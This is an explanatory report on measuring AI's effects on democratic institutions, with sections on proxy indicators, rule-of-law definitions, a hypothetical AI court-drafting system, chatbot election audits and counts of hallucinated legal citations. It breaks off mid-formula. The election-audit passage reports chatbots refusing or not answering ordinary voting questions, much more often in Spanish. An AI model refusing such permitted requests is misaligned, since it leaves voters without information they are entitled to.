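# Measuring AI's effects on democratic institutions with proxy indicators

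## Why AI's effect on democratic institutions has no direct measure

Democratic institutions are the organisations, rules and settled practices through which people choose who governs them and limit those rulers' power. The organisations include parliaments, constitutional courts and electoral commissions. The rules and practices include the secret ballot, the right to form a party, and the expectation that ministers will obey judgments that go against the government. Artificial intelligence now affects many of these institutions. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), a map of the field for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, groups the areas affected into elections and campaigns, citizens' deliberation, government institutions and services, and the social and economic conditions on which democracy rests.

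Nobody can observe directly whether AI strengthens or weakens democratic institutions. An evaluator can count deepfakes, track how long a court takes to decide cases, or ask experts for their opinion. Each of these gives some evidence about an institution but doesn't directly measure AI's effect on it.

### State, change and effect

Suppose a country's courts adopt an AI system that sorts incoming cases and drafts decisions for judges to check and sign, and someone asks whether the system has damaged the courts' independence. Suppose also, for the sake of the arithmetic, that judicial independence had a true score between 0 and 1, and that it was 0.70 the year before the courts adopted the system and is 0.62 three years later. The state of the institution is then 0.62, and the change is −0.08.

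Neither number is the effect of the AI system. During the same three years the government may have put its friends on the appointments board or cut the courts' budget. To find the effect, the evaluator needs the counterfactual: the score the courts would have reached over those years without the system. If that score is 0.65, then

effect of the AI system = 0.62 − 0.65 = −0.03

and the remaining −0.05 has other causes. If the counterfactual is 0.55, the effect is +0.07, and the system helped the courts in a country where they were getting worse anyway. The same observed fall fits both stories. Evaluators can estimate a state. They can estimate a change less well, because the difference between two uncertain scores carries the errors of both. The counterfactual they can never observe at all.

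### Indicators, proxies and indexes

A diner choosing a restaurant cares how clean the kitchen is but cannot see it. The temperature of the fridge and the number of complaints to the local council are both indicators, which are observable variables recorded as evidence about a concept, in this case cleanliness. The complaint count is also a proxy indicator, because it stands in for something the diner cannot observe and may change for other reasons. Complaints go up when the kitchen gets dirtier, but also when the restaurant gets busier or when the council puts its complaint form online. If the council combines fridge temperature, complaints and an inspector's marks into one score by a stated rule, that score is an index.

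Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. Two restaurant inspectors are reliable if they visit on the same morning and award the same marks. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. If both inspectors look only at the dining room, their marks could agree perfectly and still not reflect the state of the kitchen. Reliability is easier to check because it takes only a second inspector, while checking validity takes some independent knowledge of the kitchen.

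The same difficulty arises in the hypothetical courts, where a falling number of successful appeals might mean that judges make fewer mistakes with the AI system's help, or that losing parties cannot find the mistakes in fluent machine-drafted reasons.

### The main measuring projects

Evaluators who want a score for a country's institutions usually start from one of four projects. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, asks specialists to rate countries on fixed scales, a method called expert coding. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data cover 182 countries and that over 5,000 experts have contributed. The project aims to have five experts rate each indicator for each country and year, and a statistical model combines their ratings into a single estimate.

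Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, has published *Freedom in the World* every year since 1973. Outside analysts assess political rights and civil liberties in 195 countries and 13 territories, using news articles, official and NGO reports, field research and local contacts. Advisers vet the analysts' conclusions, and Freedom House staff make the final decisions. Freedom House says the 2025 edition involved 132 analysts and around 40 advisers.

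The World Justice Project, also based in the United States, publishes the Rule of Law Index and draws much of its data from ordinary people. Its *Index Methodology 2025* (2025) lists assessments from over 215,000 households and 4,100 surveys of legal practitioners and experts. LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) reports that the index's 2026 edition covers 143 countries and jurisdictions.

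The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators give each of over 200 economies six separate scores, including Rule of Law and Control of Corruption. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Bank's team calculates the scores entirely from 35 existing sources, some of them surveys of households and firms and the rest expert assessments. These sources include V-Dem, Freedom House and the World Justice Project, so a decline that appears in all three and in the Bank's indicators does not amount to four independent findings.

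All four describe the state of institutions. V-Dem also runs a digital society survey on the politics of the internet and social media, but the answers describe a state too. Jiang and colleagues write that the World Bank's indicators lack the detail needed to attribute changes to specific policy actions. Attributing a change to a particular technology is at least as hard.

### Why only proxies exist

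People who study democracy do not agree on what it is beyond "a vague notion of rule by the people", according to Coppedge and colleagues. From the literature they draw seven principles: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative, egalitarian, majoritarian and consensual. V-Dem publishes full indices for the first five, but the team could not find a defensible way to measure the other two fully. Some of the principles also conflict, since protecting individual liberties can limit what a majority may do. An AI tool that helped a government carry out the majority's wishes faster might therefore count as a gain on one principle and a loss on another.

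The disagreement extends to particular items. V-Dem treats freedom of association as one of the five parts of its Electoral Democracy Index. When the World Bank's team revised its indicators in 2025, it removed 27 political indicators. These included measures of the right to associate and assemble, which it dropped on the ground that research linking those rights to economic outcomes was still modest. Jiang and colleagues report that scores with and without the 27 correlate at 0.99. That is reassuring for comparing countries but less so for studying AI, because a correlation across some 200 very different economies can stay that high while a few countries change on exactly the items removed. If police use face recognition to identify protesters, for example, the damage would appear in measures of freedom of assembly.

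Even when an event is clearly dated, it may be hard to classify as harm to democracy. George and Klaus recount the Romanian presidential election of 2024, in which a court annulled the first round after reports that a Russian operation had used AI, among other digital means, to sway it. The episode could count as harm to an election or as a successful check on abuse. Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, note that scholars disagree about whether a threat that institutions repel counts as erosion, and whether a change in norms or rhetoric counts when no institution changes with it.

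The term "AI" is also imprecise. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026), a report for the Packard Foundation, draws on interviews with 40 people whose work involves both subjects. The interviewees used "AI" for a set of tools, an industry, a political economy and a physical infrastructure. One researcher could study chatbots' answers about voting and another could study technology firms' lobbying, and both could claim to measure AI's effect on democracy while having no data in common.

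In Turkey, two careful measures of democracy diverged sharply. From 2000 to 2012, V-Dem's expert ratings moved in step with an index that the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built from more objective facts, such as the competitiveness of elections and the existence of term limits. After 2012, V-Dem's score fell steeply, while the objective index stayed roughly level through 2020. Baron and colleagues examined a dataset of dated events and found a surge in 2013, when the government violently repressed protests, and another in 2016, when it answered a failed coup with mass arrests. Facts like term limits would not reflect such events, and Baron and colleagues conclude that the objective index understates Turkey's decline. That reading is plausible, but the event data are not neutral, because researchers have to judge which events to include and how to classify them.

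Institutions also change slowly. According to Baron and colleagues, definitions of democratic erosion share the idea that it happens piecemeal and over time, unlike a coup. Coppedge and colleagues describe today's regimes as the product of processes that unfold over decades, perhaps centuries, even if the final break is sometimes sudden. AI developers, however, replace their models within months. By the time a shift in judicial independence became visible in the invented country, its courts could be using a system several versions newer than the one that began the shift. Some of the instruments are slow too. The Asian Barometer, a household survey among the World Bank's sources, appears every three to five years, and the Bank's team reuses the last result in between, so three years of unchanged opinion in that source may reflect a single survey.

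The small number of countries also makes AI's effect hard to isolate. A drug trial can recruit thousands of patients, but the world has only about 200 states. Only 88 of them were democracies in the latest V-Dem count that George and Klaus cite, and steep declines are rarer still. Baron and colleagues name just five countries whose V-Dem scores fell as sharply as Turkey's over the same period: Bolivia, Hungary, Nicaragua, Thailand and Venezuela. Six cases with different economies, constitutions and histories are too few to separate a dozen possible causes. Long historical series are of limited help, because one year in a country closely resembles the next and generative AI is present only in the last few years.

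Finally, no comparable country is without AI. Companies sell the same models across borders, so most countries got them at about the same time. A 2024 Ernst & Young survey that George and Klaus cite found that 64 percent of US federal employees, and 51 percent of state and local ones, used an AI application daily or several times a week. Places with very little AI tend to have poor internet access or a government that restricts it, so they would be a bad stand-in for, say, Denmark without AI. Comparing the years before and after AI's arrival is also difficult, because democracy was already in decline. In the V-Dem data that George and Klaus report, far more people have lived in countries moving towards autocracy than in countries moving towards democracy since 2009, well over a decade before chatbots reached the general public. Those earlier years were not free of AI in the broad sense either,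 because recommendation algorithms were already shaping what people read.

An evaluator can estimate some effects better by comparing places within one country than by comparing countries. If a country installs an AI system in some court districts a year before others, comparing the districts could give a fair estimate of the system's effect on how long cases take. Its effect on judicial independence is harder to estimate this way, because all the districts share one supreme court, one appointments board and one government that might pressure them.

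### Who has to make these assessments

Several groups must now assess AI's effects on democratic institutions even though no direct measure exists. Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, and the companies must consider how their recommender systems and other algorithms contribute to them. The requirement has applied to the first such companies since 2023, and they publish the results in risk reports.

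Developers of AI models have a similar duty under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had to assess and mitigate that risk. The legal definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. It does not mention democratic processes, which the Act links to systemic risk only in its explanatory preamble. Neither law sets a scale for companies to use when measuring harm to an election or a court.

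The relevant treaty for states is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which commits governments that join it to identify and assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a month later Albania became the 21st signatory, by the Council's count. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a wait of at least three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In June 2026, the Dutch government's register entry for the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed no date of entry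 into force for the EU.

Researchers and funders make these assessments voluntarily. The people whom Shevin and colleagues interviewed wanted independent measurement as a precondition for monitoring, regulation and accountability. Their support is unsurprising, since many of them work for foundations and research institutes that would fund or conduct it, but they also complained that most of the data on AI's effects on jobs come from the companies themselves and that credible independent sources do not exist. Evaluators of elections and courts face much the same imbalance, because the firms that must report on their own systems also hold the usage records.

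## Defining the rule of law precisely enough to measure

The EU's laws set no scale for harm to a court, so evaluators have to decide what counts as harm. Most lawyers would accept that the rule of law means government under known rules rather than at a ruler's whim, but they disagree about whether it also includes human rights, honest officials or low crime. In *How to Measure the Rule of Law*, the economist Stefan Voigt (2009) suggests that development experts may agree that the rule of law is important only because each defines it differently.

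### From a broad idea to a score

Political scientists have had the same difficulty with democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier 2001) divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is the specific definition a researcher adopts from that range. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases against the definition, from a single count to a complex index. Scores are the results, which may be numbers or categories. Researchers normally work down the levels, but they may go back and revise the indicators or even the definition if the scores are implausible.

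For Adcock and Collier, validity concerns only the relation between the scores, the indicators and the systematized concept, which is the specific definition a study adopts. They give the example of Mexico before 2000, the year its long-dominant party finally lost a presidential election. Suppose an indicator of democracy gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for those earlier years, and a reader objects. If the reader thinks the indicator measures the study's definition poorly, evidence can help answer the objection. If the reader thinks the definition itself is wrong, perhaps because it ignores poverty, better data on elections will not help.

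Evaluators of AI in courts will hear both objections. If a study finds no damage and a critic replies that the system treats migrants worse than citizens, the critic is disputing the measurement if the study's definition covers equal treatment, and the definition if it doesn't. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to justify their definition by the goals of their research rather than insist that the background concept rules out every alternative. They also consider a one-sentence definition insufficient, and say researchers should set out the parts of the concept and how it differs from related concepts.

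Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt this scheme to the evaluation of generative AI. They keep the background and systematized concepts but rename the two lower levels "measurement instruments" and "measurements". Adcock and Collier use "indicator" for both a variable and the procedure that produces its value. Wallach and colleagues use it only for the variable, and they treat choosing variables as part of systematizing the concept. Their instruments are the means of getting values, such as instructions for annotators, trained classifiers and aggregation rules.

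Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, a team picks the groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and then lists observable patterns, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator. The team counts the number of times each one occurs in a model's output and adds the counts to get the amount of demeaning text. The team chooses who will do the counting, whether linguists, crowdworkers or members of the groups, only after it has defined the indicators. People with no technical training can contribute before the counting starts. For instance, a disabled reader might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

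Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often appear to "jump from background concepts to measurement instruments". StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, start from a general definition of a stereotype and go straight to tasks for crowdworkers. The workers have to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and they may disagree over whether, say, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. Wallach and colleagues base this complaint on a few well-known benchmarks, not a survey of the field, and they grant that most of the mathematics benchmarks they discuss involve some light systematizing.

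A developer could make the same jump with a system that drafts court rulings. It could run the system on 1,000 old cases, find that the drafts reach the judges' original result in 94 percent of them, and announce that the system is safe for the rule of law. The test might show that the system is predictable, but it does not measure whether judges stay independent. If the old judgments wrongly favoured the government, high agreement would be a bad sign.

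### Thin and thick definitions

Legal theorists commonly divide definitions of the rule of law into thin and thick. Thin definitions concern the law's form and the institutions that apply it. They require laws to be general, public and predictable, and independent courts to apply them to everyone, including the government. Thick definitions add requirements about the law's content, usually human rights, democracy or equality.

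In *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?*, Papadaki (2025) cites the legal philosophers Joseph Raz, Lon Fuller and John Finnis for the thin view. Fuller's version, which Voigt uses, has eight requirements. Laws must be general, publicly announced, not retroactive, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and stable over time, and officials must follow them. Voigt adds the means of putting such laws into effect, including independent judges and prosecutors, ways of holding judges to the law, and a fair trial within a reasonable time.

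Papadaki places John Locke, who added property rights, and the English jurist A. V. Dicey, who added legal equality, on the thick side. Thomas Aquinas went further, holding that an unjust law is no law at all. Papadaki also adopts a thick definition, which combines the formal requirements with the protection of pluralism and equal citizenship.

Scholars disagree about where thin definitions end and thick ones begin. Papadaki counts the separation of powers as a thick addition and lists Friedrich Hayek among the thick theorists, while Voigt puts the separation of powers in the thin version and draws on Hayek to describe it. An evaluator who reports using "a thin definition" therefore needs to list its attributes so that readers know what it includes.

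Voigt measures the thin version because scholars are more likely to agree on it and because a thick definition combines things that are better studied separately. If an index that includes democracy predicts economic growth, nobody can tell whether the cause is the formal quality of the laws or the way the country chooses its legislators. Adcock and Collier report a similar argument for minimal definitions of democracy: anyone studying how democracy affects economic equality has to leave economic equality out of the definition. Likewise, if an evaluator studying AI in courts defines the rule of law as requiring judges to write their own decisions, every court that adopts AI drafting software will fail by definition, and the evaluator can't find out whether the software does harm.

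The main argument against thin definitions is that a repressive government can meet them. Suppose a government bans criticism of the president in a clear, published statute, and the police use a language model to find every offending post. Enforcement becomes more consistent, because software can apply a rule far more uniformly than a police force can. An evaluator using a thin definition may therefore report a gain, while one using a thick definition would report a loss because freedom of expression has collapsed.

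The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, takes an intermediate position in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025). It calls the rule of law "an empty shell" without access to human rights, but it covers rights and democracy only where they bear on a specific aspect of the rule of law. The checklist's seven benchmarks are legality, legal certainty, prevention of abuse of power, checks and balances, equality and non-discrimination, access to justice, and constitutional review.

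An evaluator using a thin definition would mostly study statutes, how judges are appointed and removed, whether courts treat similar cases alike, and whether the government obeys judgments. An evaluator using a thick definition would also study what the laws allow the state to do to people and which groups are harmed.

### What two published indices include

V-Dem and the World Justice Project both publish a rule of law index, but their contents differ considerably. *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (V-Dem Institute, 2026) lists 14 indicators for V-Dem's index. The World Justice Project uses eight factors, each covering several narrower items.

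| Subject | V-Dem: 14 indicators | World Justice Project: 8 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Access to justice; high court independence; lower court independence; judicial accountability | Civil justice; criminal justice |
| Limits on government | Compliance with the high court; compliance with the judiciary; executive respect for the constitution | Constraints on government powers |
| Corruption | Executive bribery; executive embezzlement and theft; judicial corruption; public sector bribery; public sector theft | Absence of corruption |
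| Laws and administration | Transparent laws with predictable enforcement; rigorous and impartial public administration | Regulatory enforcement; open government |
| Rights | No separate indicator | Fundamental rights |
| Crime and violence | No separate indicator | Order and security |

The World Justice Project's definition is thick, since it includes fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. V-Dem's is closer to thin, except that five of its 14 indicators concern bribery or theft. Including judicial corruption makes sense because a judge who sells judgments is not applying the law. The case for including theft by public employees in general is weaker, since it can coexist with honest and independent courts.

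How an index defines the rule of law affects which uses of AI can change its score. If a finance ministry used AI to catch officials who embezzle, V-Dem's index could rise while judges were losing their independence. If police used AI to reduce burglary, the World Justice Project's index could rise and V-Dem's might not change.

V-Dem also reports what proportion of each indicator's variation is unique to it rather than shared with the other indicators in the index. The figure is 0.58 for high court independence and 0.59 for lower court independence, compared with 0.43 for executive embezzlement and 0.40 for impartial administration. A country's overall score is therefore a better guide to how honest and impartial its officials are than to how independent its judges are.

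An evaluator of AI in courts might do better with V-Dem's index of judicial constraints on the executive, which uses just five of the 14 indicators: the independence of high and lower courts, the government's compliance with each, and its respect for the constitution. V-Dem also has an index of equality before the law and individual liberty, with ten indicators that include torture, forced labour and freedom of religion. Although its variable name, v2xcl_rol, contains the usual abbreviation for "rule of law", the index shares only three of its ten indicators with V-Dem's rule of law index, so an evaluator has to check which indicators each index includes.

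### The World Bank's changing definition

The best-known dispute over such definitions concerns the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, Kurtz and Schrank call the indicators' definitions "ad hoc and/or inconsistent" and trace three versions of "rule of law". In 1999 the Bank's team defined it as the respect of citizens and the state for the rules that govern their interactions. In 2005 the team defined it as the quality of contract enforcement, the police and the courts, along with the likelihood of crime and violence. In 2006 the team combined the two ideas, defining it as the extent to which people have confidence in society's rules and abide by them, in particular with regard to contracts, police, courts and crime. Kurtz and Schrank object that the team didn't explain the changes or discuss their implications for the scores.

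Kurtz and Schrank use Italy to show why this matters. Its rule of law score fell from 0.97 for 1996 to 0.37 for 2006, which put it below Botswana and Jordan. They ask whether Italy had really changed so much, or whether the Bank's team had shifted its attention from informal relationships, which are important in the Italian economy, to formal bodies such as the police and courts. The example is weaker than it looks because they appear to take both scores from a single table that the team published in 2007, and a change of wording between editions can't explain a difference between two years in one edition. A change in the underlying sources or a real decline could explain it.

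Kurtz and Schrank's complaint about property rights is more convincing. The Bank's score used data on expropriation, although the definition did not mention property. They point out that seizing property sometimes serves the law. American prosecutors, for example, can seize the assets of suspected criminal organisations before a conviction, under a statute that some observers credit with the decline of the Mafia.

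*Growth and Governance* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2006), the World Bank team's reply to an earlier article by Kurtz and Schrank, accused the two critics of shifting definitions themselves, from "malgovernance" to the quality of public administration to the state's ability to carry out its goals. It added that the distinction was not very important, because the different aspects of governance tend to go together across countries. *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2009) defended the team's definitions more fully against another critic, M. A. Thomas. It argued that scholars do not agree on what governance means, so it was reasonable to propose definitions based on existing ones, and that waiting for consensus would paralyse measurement. It also argued that anyone with a better definition was free to build a rival indicator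 and show that the results differed.

The World Bank authors are right that disagreement among scholars is no reason to stop measuring. But free competition between publishers doesn't justify one publisher changing its own definition without explanation, which was Kurtz and Schrank's main charge. The demand for different results is fair, and Voigt partly meets it. He split the rule of law into eight dimensions and found that the correlations between pairs were usually very low. The World Bank authors compared broader aspects of governance, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but Voigt's is a good reason not to assume that the parts of the rule of law move together.

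The Bank has since fixed some of this. Jiang and colleagues now define the rule of law as the perceived extent to which people and organisations "respect and follow the rules of society", and they name property rights alongside contracts, police, courts and crime. They have also recalculated every score back to 1996 using the revised method. What the definition should include is still debatable. Voigt, for example, deliberately excludes how far citizens obey the law and how well the state controls crime, both of which remain in the Bank's definition.

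### Defining the rule of law for the invented courts

The country whose courts adopt an AI system is hypothetical. Its justice ministry buys the system from a private company and installs it in the lower courts, which hear disputes over rent, debts and welfare benefits. The government is a party in the benefit cases. The system sorts each new claim into a fast or an ordinary track and drafts a decision with reasons, which the judge can sign, change or reject.

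From the background concept, the evaluator selects three attributes that the system could plausibly affect:

| Attribute | Definition | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to justice | People with a legal claim can bring it to a court, be heard, and get a decision in reasonable time at a cost they can bear. | The system puts complex claims on the fast track, where claimants get no hearing. |
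| Judicial independence | Judges decide cases on the law and the facts, free from control or pressure by the government, the parties or anyone else. | Ministry officials have the company adjust how the system drafts benefit decisions. |
| Reasoned and predictable decisions | Courts give reasons that the parties can understand and contest, and they decide like cases alike. | Drafts cite evidence that nobody submitted, or two identical claims get opposite results. |

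This thin definition leaves out corruption, crime and the work of regulators. For example, if automatic sorting stopped clerks from taking bribes to move cases up the queue, the evaluator would record shorter waits but not the fall in bribery. This omission is acceptable as long as the evaluator states it and doesn't claim that the system has no effect on corruption.

The third attribute has two parts that may move in opposite directions. Drafting decisions with AI could make outcomes more uniform but the reasons for them more generic and harder to contest. The evaluator should score the two parts separately before considering any formula for combining them.

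A thick definition would lengthen the list. The evaluator might add equal treatment and compare results for citizens and migrants with similar claims. They might also add fundamental rights, which would cover the privacy of the files that the company's system reads. If they included democratic control, they would check whether parliament had ever voted on the system.

A thick definition could also reverse a finding. Suppose the law allows a landlord to evict a tenant who is two months behind with the rent, and the courts' backlog used to delay eviction by about half a year. With machine drafts, the order takes three weeks. The courts have improved on the three thin attributes, because landlords get a lawful decision sooner and tenants in the same position get the same result. An evaluator whose definition included a right to housing would record a loss. Voigt leaves such rights out, arguing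 that a state can't provide them without departing from general rules. Thick theorists would reply that evicting people faster doesn't obviously make a court better. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, so the evaluator has to choose a definition and tell readers in which direction it shifts the result.

### When software drafts the decision

Older definitions assume that the official who issues a decision also made it. V-Dem, for example, measures high court independence by asking experts how often the court merely reflects the government's wishes in important cases, regardless of its sincere view of the law. A judge in the invented country might receive 40 drafts a day from the system and sign each one because it looks right. By the usual test this judge is independent, because nobody is applying pressure and the judge sincerely agrees with every draft, even though the system has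 in practice decided the cases.

To cover this situation, the definition needs two further requirements. The judge must be able to give reasons for the decision in their own words and answer points that the draft left out. The judge must also be able to depart from the draft in practice, which takes more than formal authority to reject it. A judge has little chance to use that authority if the ministry expects 40 decisions a day, or demands a written justification for each rejected draft and none for an accepted one.

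Neither requirement is specific to AI. In many countries, clerks draft decisions for judges, and a judge can also sign a clerk's draft without much thought. But a judge can question a clerk about a draft, and different clerks make different mistakes, while one AI system may repeat the same mistake in every courtroom in the country. The evaluator should still word both requirements to apply to any draft, whoever or whatever produced it. This keeps AI out of the definition and allows a fair comparison with courts where clerks still write the drafts.

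Adcock and Collier call this sort of change a "friendly amendment". Their example comes from Central and South America, where some civilian governments won reasonably free elections but had little authority over matters the military reserved for itself. These countries scored high under definitions of democracy based on electoral procedure. Scholars therefore added a requirement that the elected government have the power to rule. The amendment kept the original idea and closed a gap that earlier cases had not exposed. A judge who holds office but can't in practice depart from a draft is in a similar position to those governments.

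The Venice Commission has amended its definition along these lines. The 2025 Checklist's section on digital technology in courts separates software for managing a court from software that helps a judge assess facts and apply the law. For the second kind, assessors must ask whether the law forbids decisions that rest solely on the system's recommendation, and whether people can challenge the system's design, its use in their case and its recommendation. The Commission wants judges to decide "on their own responsibility".

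The Checklist covers much of what the invented courts need, but it has two gaps. First, it deals with legal safeguards, so a country could pass by enacting the right statute even if its judges signed drafts without reading them. Second, the line between management and judging is hard to draw. Sorting claims may decide who wins if the fast track has no hearings, even though it looks like management. The Commission accepts AI for tasks including legal research and filling in standard fields of a judgment, which are some way short of drafting the reasons.

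### Does the failure carry over to AI?

Assessments of AI also fail to define the concept they measure. Wallach and colleagues found this problem in tests of language models, which involve far simpler concepts than the rule of law. Papadaki observes that the legal debate on AI and the rule of law has concentrated on due process. Many participants are therefore using a thin definition, whether or not they chose it.

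An imprecise definition is also likely to have worse consequences for AI evaluations than it did for country indices. The World Bank's researchers could argue that their choice of definition made little difference because well-governed countries tend to do well on everything. Evaluators of an AI system can't rely on that pattern, because the system could make the same courts faster, more uniform and less independent within a year. A single verdict on "the rule of law" would then depend on which of those changes the evaluator counted, and companies that assess their own products have an obvious interest in counting speed.

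Evaluators of a single system have one advantage over the makers of indices. V-Dem needs a definition that works in very different countries, while the evaluator of the invented courts only needs one that works in a single judiciary, and can ask judges, lawyers and claimants about it before the system is switched on. If a later version of the software exposes another gap, the evaluator can amend the definition, as long as they rescore the earlier years under the new wording.

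## Choosing indicators between the AI system and the institution

The evaluator of the invented courts has defined access to justice, judicial independence, and reasoned and predictable decisions, and now has to choose what to record as evidence of each. An AI system affects an institution through a series of events with five stages, and the evaluator can measure at any point in the series.

| Stage | Question | Voters who ask chatbots how to vote | The invented courts |
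|---|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | What does the system do when someone tests it? | Share of answers with a wrong deadline | Share of drafts that cite evidence nobody submitted |
| Exposure | How many people or decisions does it reach, and how often? | Number of voters who ask | Share of claims that the system sorts or drafts |
| Response | What do people or officials do with the output? | Share of voters who act on a wrong answer | Share of drafts that judges sign unchanged |
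| Institutional action | What does the institution then do? | Number of ballots that officials reject as late | Decisions the courts issue, and how fast |
| State of the institution | What condition is the institution in? | Expert ratings of how free and fair the election was | Expert ratings of lower court independence |

Indicators closer to the institution are harder to measure than those closer to the AI system. A researcher can ask a chatbot a thousand questions in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update. Finding out what voters did with the answers requires a survey, and finding out whether the election was less fair requires experts, observers and probably several years of data.

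Indicators closer to the institution are more directly linked to its condition but can be harder to attribute to AI. A wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer harms an election only if a voter reads it, believes it and misses the vote. A fall in expert ratings of an election concerns the election itself, but it may have nothing to do with AI.

### Testing what chatbots tell voters

Three research teams tested AI systems on American voters' questions before the November 2026 midterm elections. Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked chatbots and Google's AI overviews when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that about 92 to 95 percent of the answers were accurate. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and some models refused to answer.

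A much larger audit found more errors. The group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to analyse 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races, using questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports that in an October sample of answers on voting logistics, 13.9 percent were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

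States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports error rates of 6.9 percent for Google AI and 8.2 percent for ChatGPT in a first round of testing, and zero for both in a second round in early 2026.

An evaluator could therefore write that chatbots get voting information wrong 14 percent of the time, 5 to 8 percent of the time, or never. The choice of platforms explains only part of the gap, because ChatGPT's error rate was about 10 percent in one audit and zero in another. The audits also used different questions, dates and definitions of an error. States United Democracy Center counted verifiable factual errors, and found that accurate answers were often incomplete or failed to direct voters to official sources. If a chatbot gives the right polling day but leaves out that the voter must bring identification, its answer contains no false statement but could cause the voter to skip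 a required step, which is one of the harms Gardner describes.

Refusals also complicate the score. In the Dewey Digital data, 32 percent of Spanish answers about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. If a chatbot is right in 95 percent of the answers it gives, a voter gets a correct answer 82 percent of the time in English (0.86 × 0.95) but only 65 percent of the time in Spanish (0.68 × 0.95). An audit that scored only completed answers would report 95 percent accuracy in both languages. Whether failing to answer is worse than answering wrongly depends on the voter, so the evaluator should report the two separately.

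Legal research tools have been tested in similar ways. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that tools that look up documents before answering still invented material at rates of 17 to 33 percent. These rates are a reason to check a tool's output, but they don't measure how many lawyers skip the check.

### From exposure to response

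The same error rate matters more when a system reaches more people. Bode and Groome report that in a study of questions people asked Grok and ChatGPT, Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5 and 18 percent were political, and most of those were straightforward requests for facts. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students American firms hire for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent the year before.

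Spending on political advertising is a rougher indicator of exposure. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026), which cites Poynter, reports that spending for the 2026 midterms was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies at most about $62,000 in 2024, a presidential election year, so some of the growth may come from better detection of the ads. Disclosure is a poor way to find them. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI.

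The $187 million total also counts every dollar the same, although some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage and others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The total measures what campaigns paid to promote the ads, which depends on the price of airtime as well as on how many people watched.

To get from exposure to harm, an evaluator has to know how people respond, and this is where the evidence usually runs out. Take 100,000 American adults. About 8,000 of them would have asked a chatbot about the election, going by a Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite. Assume that each asked one question about how to vote and that 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead. Then

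8,000 × 0.059 = 472 people received a potentially harmful answer.

If one in ten of the 472 voters acted on the wrong date, about 47 were misled, but if only one in a hundred did, the number is about 5. None of the three audits measured this fraction, and the final estimate depends entirely on it. Some of the 472 would also have seen the correct date on a poster or heard it from a neighbour.

### Why incident counts mislead

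Counting incidents seems to avoid this problem, because an incident is something that has already gone wrong. The best-known count covers court filings. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting decisions like this one in 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists each decision with the court, the party who used AI, the tool if known, and the penalty.

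Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions in the database at the end of December 2025. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The total more than tripled in eleven months, but this doesn't establish that the underlying problem tripled, or even grew.

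The number of reports depends on two quantities:

reports = true number of incidents × detection rate

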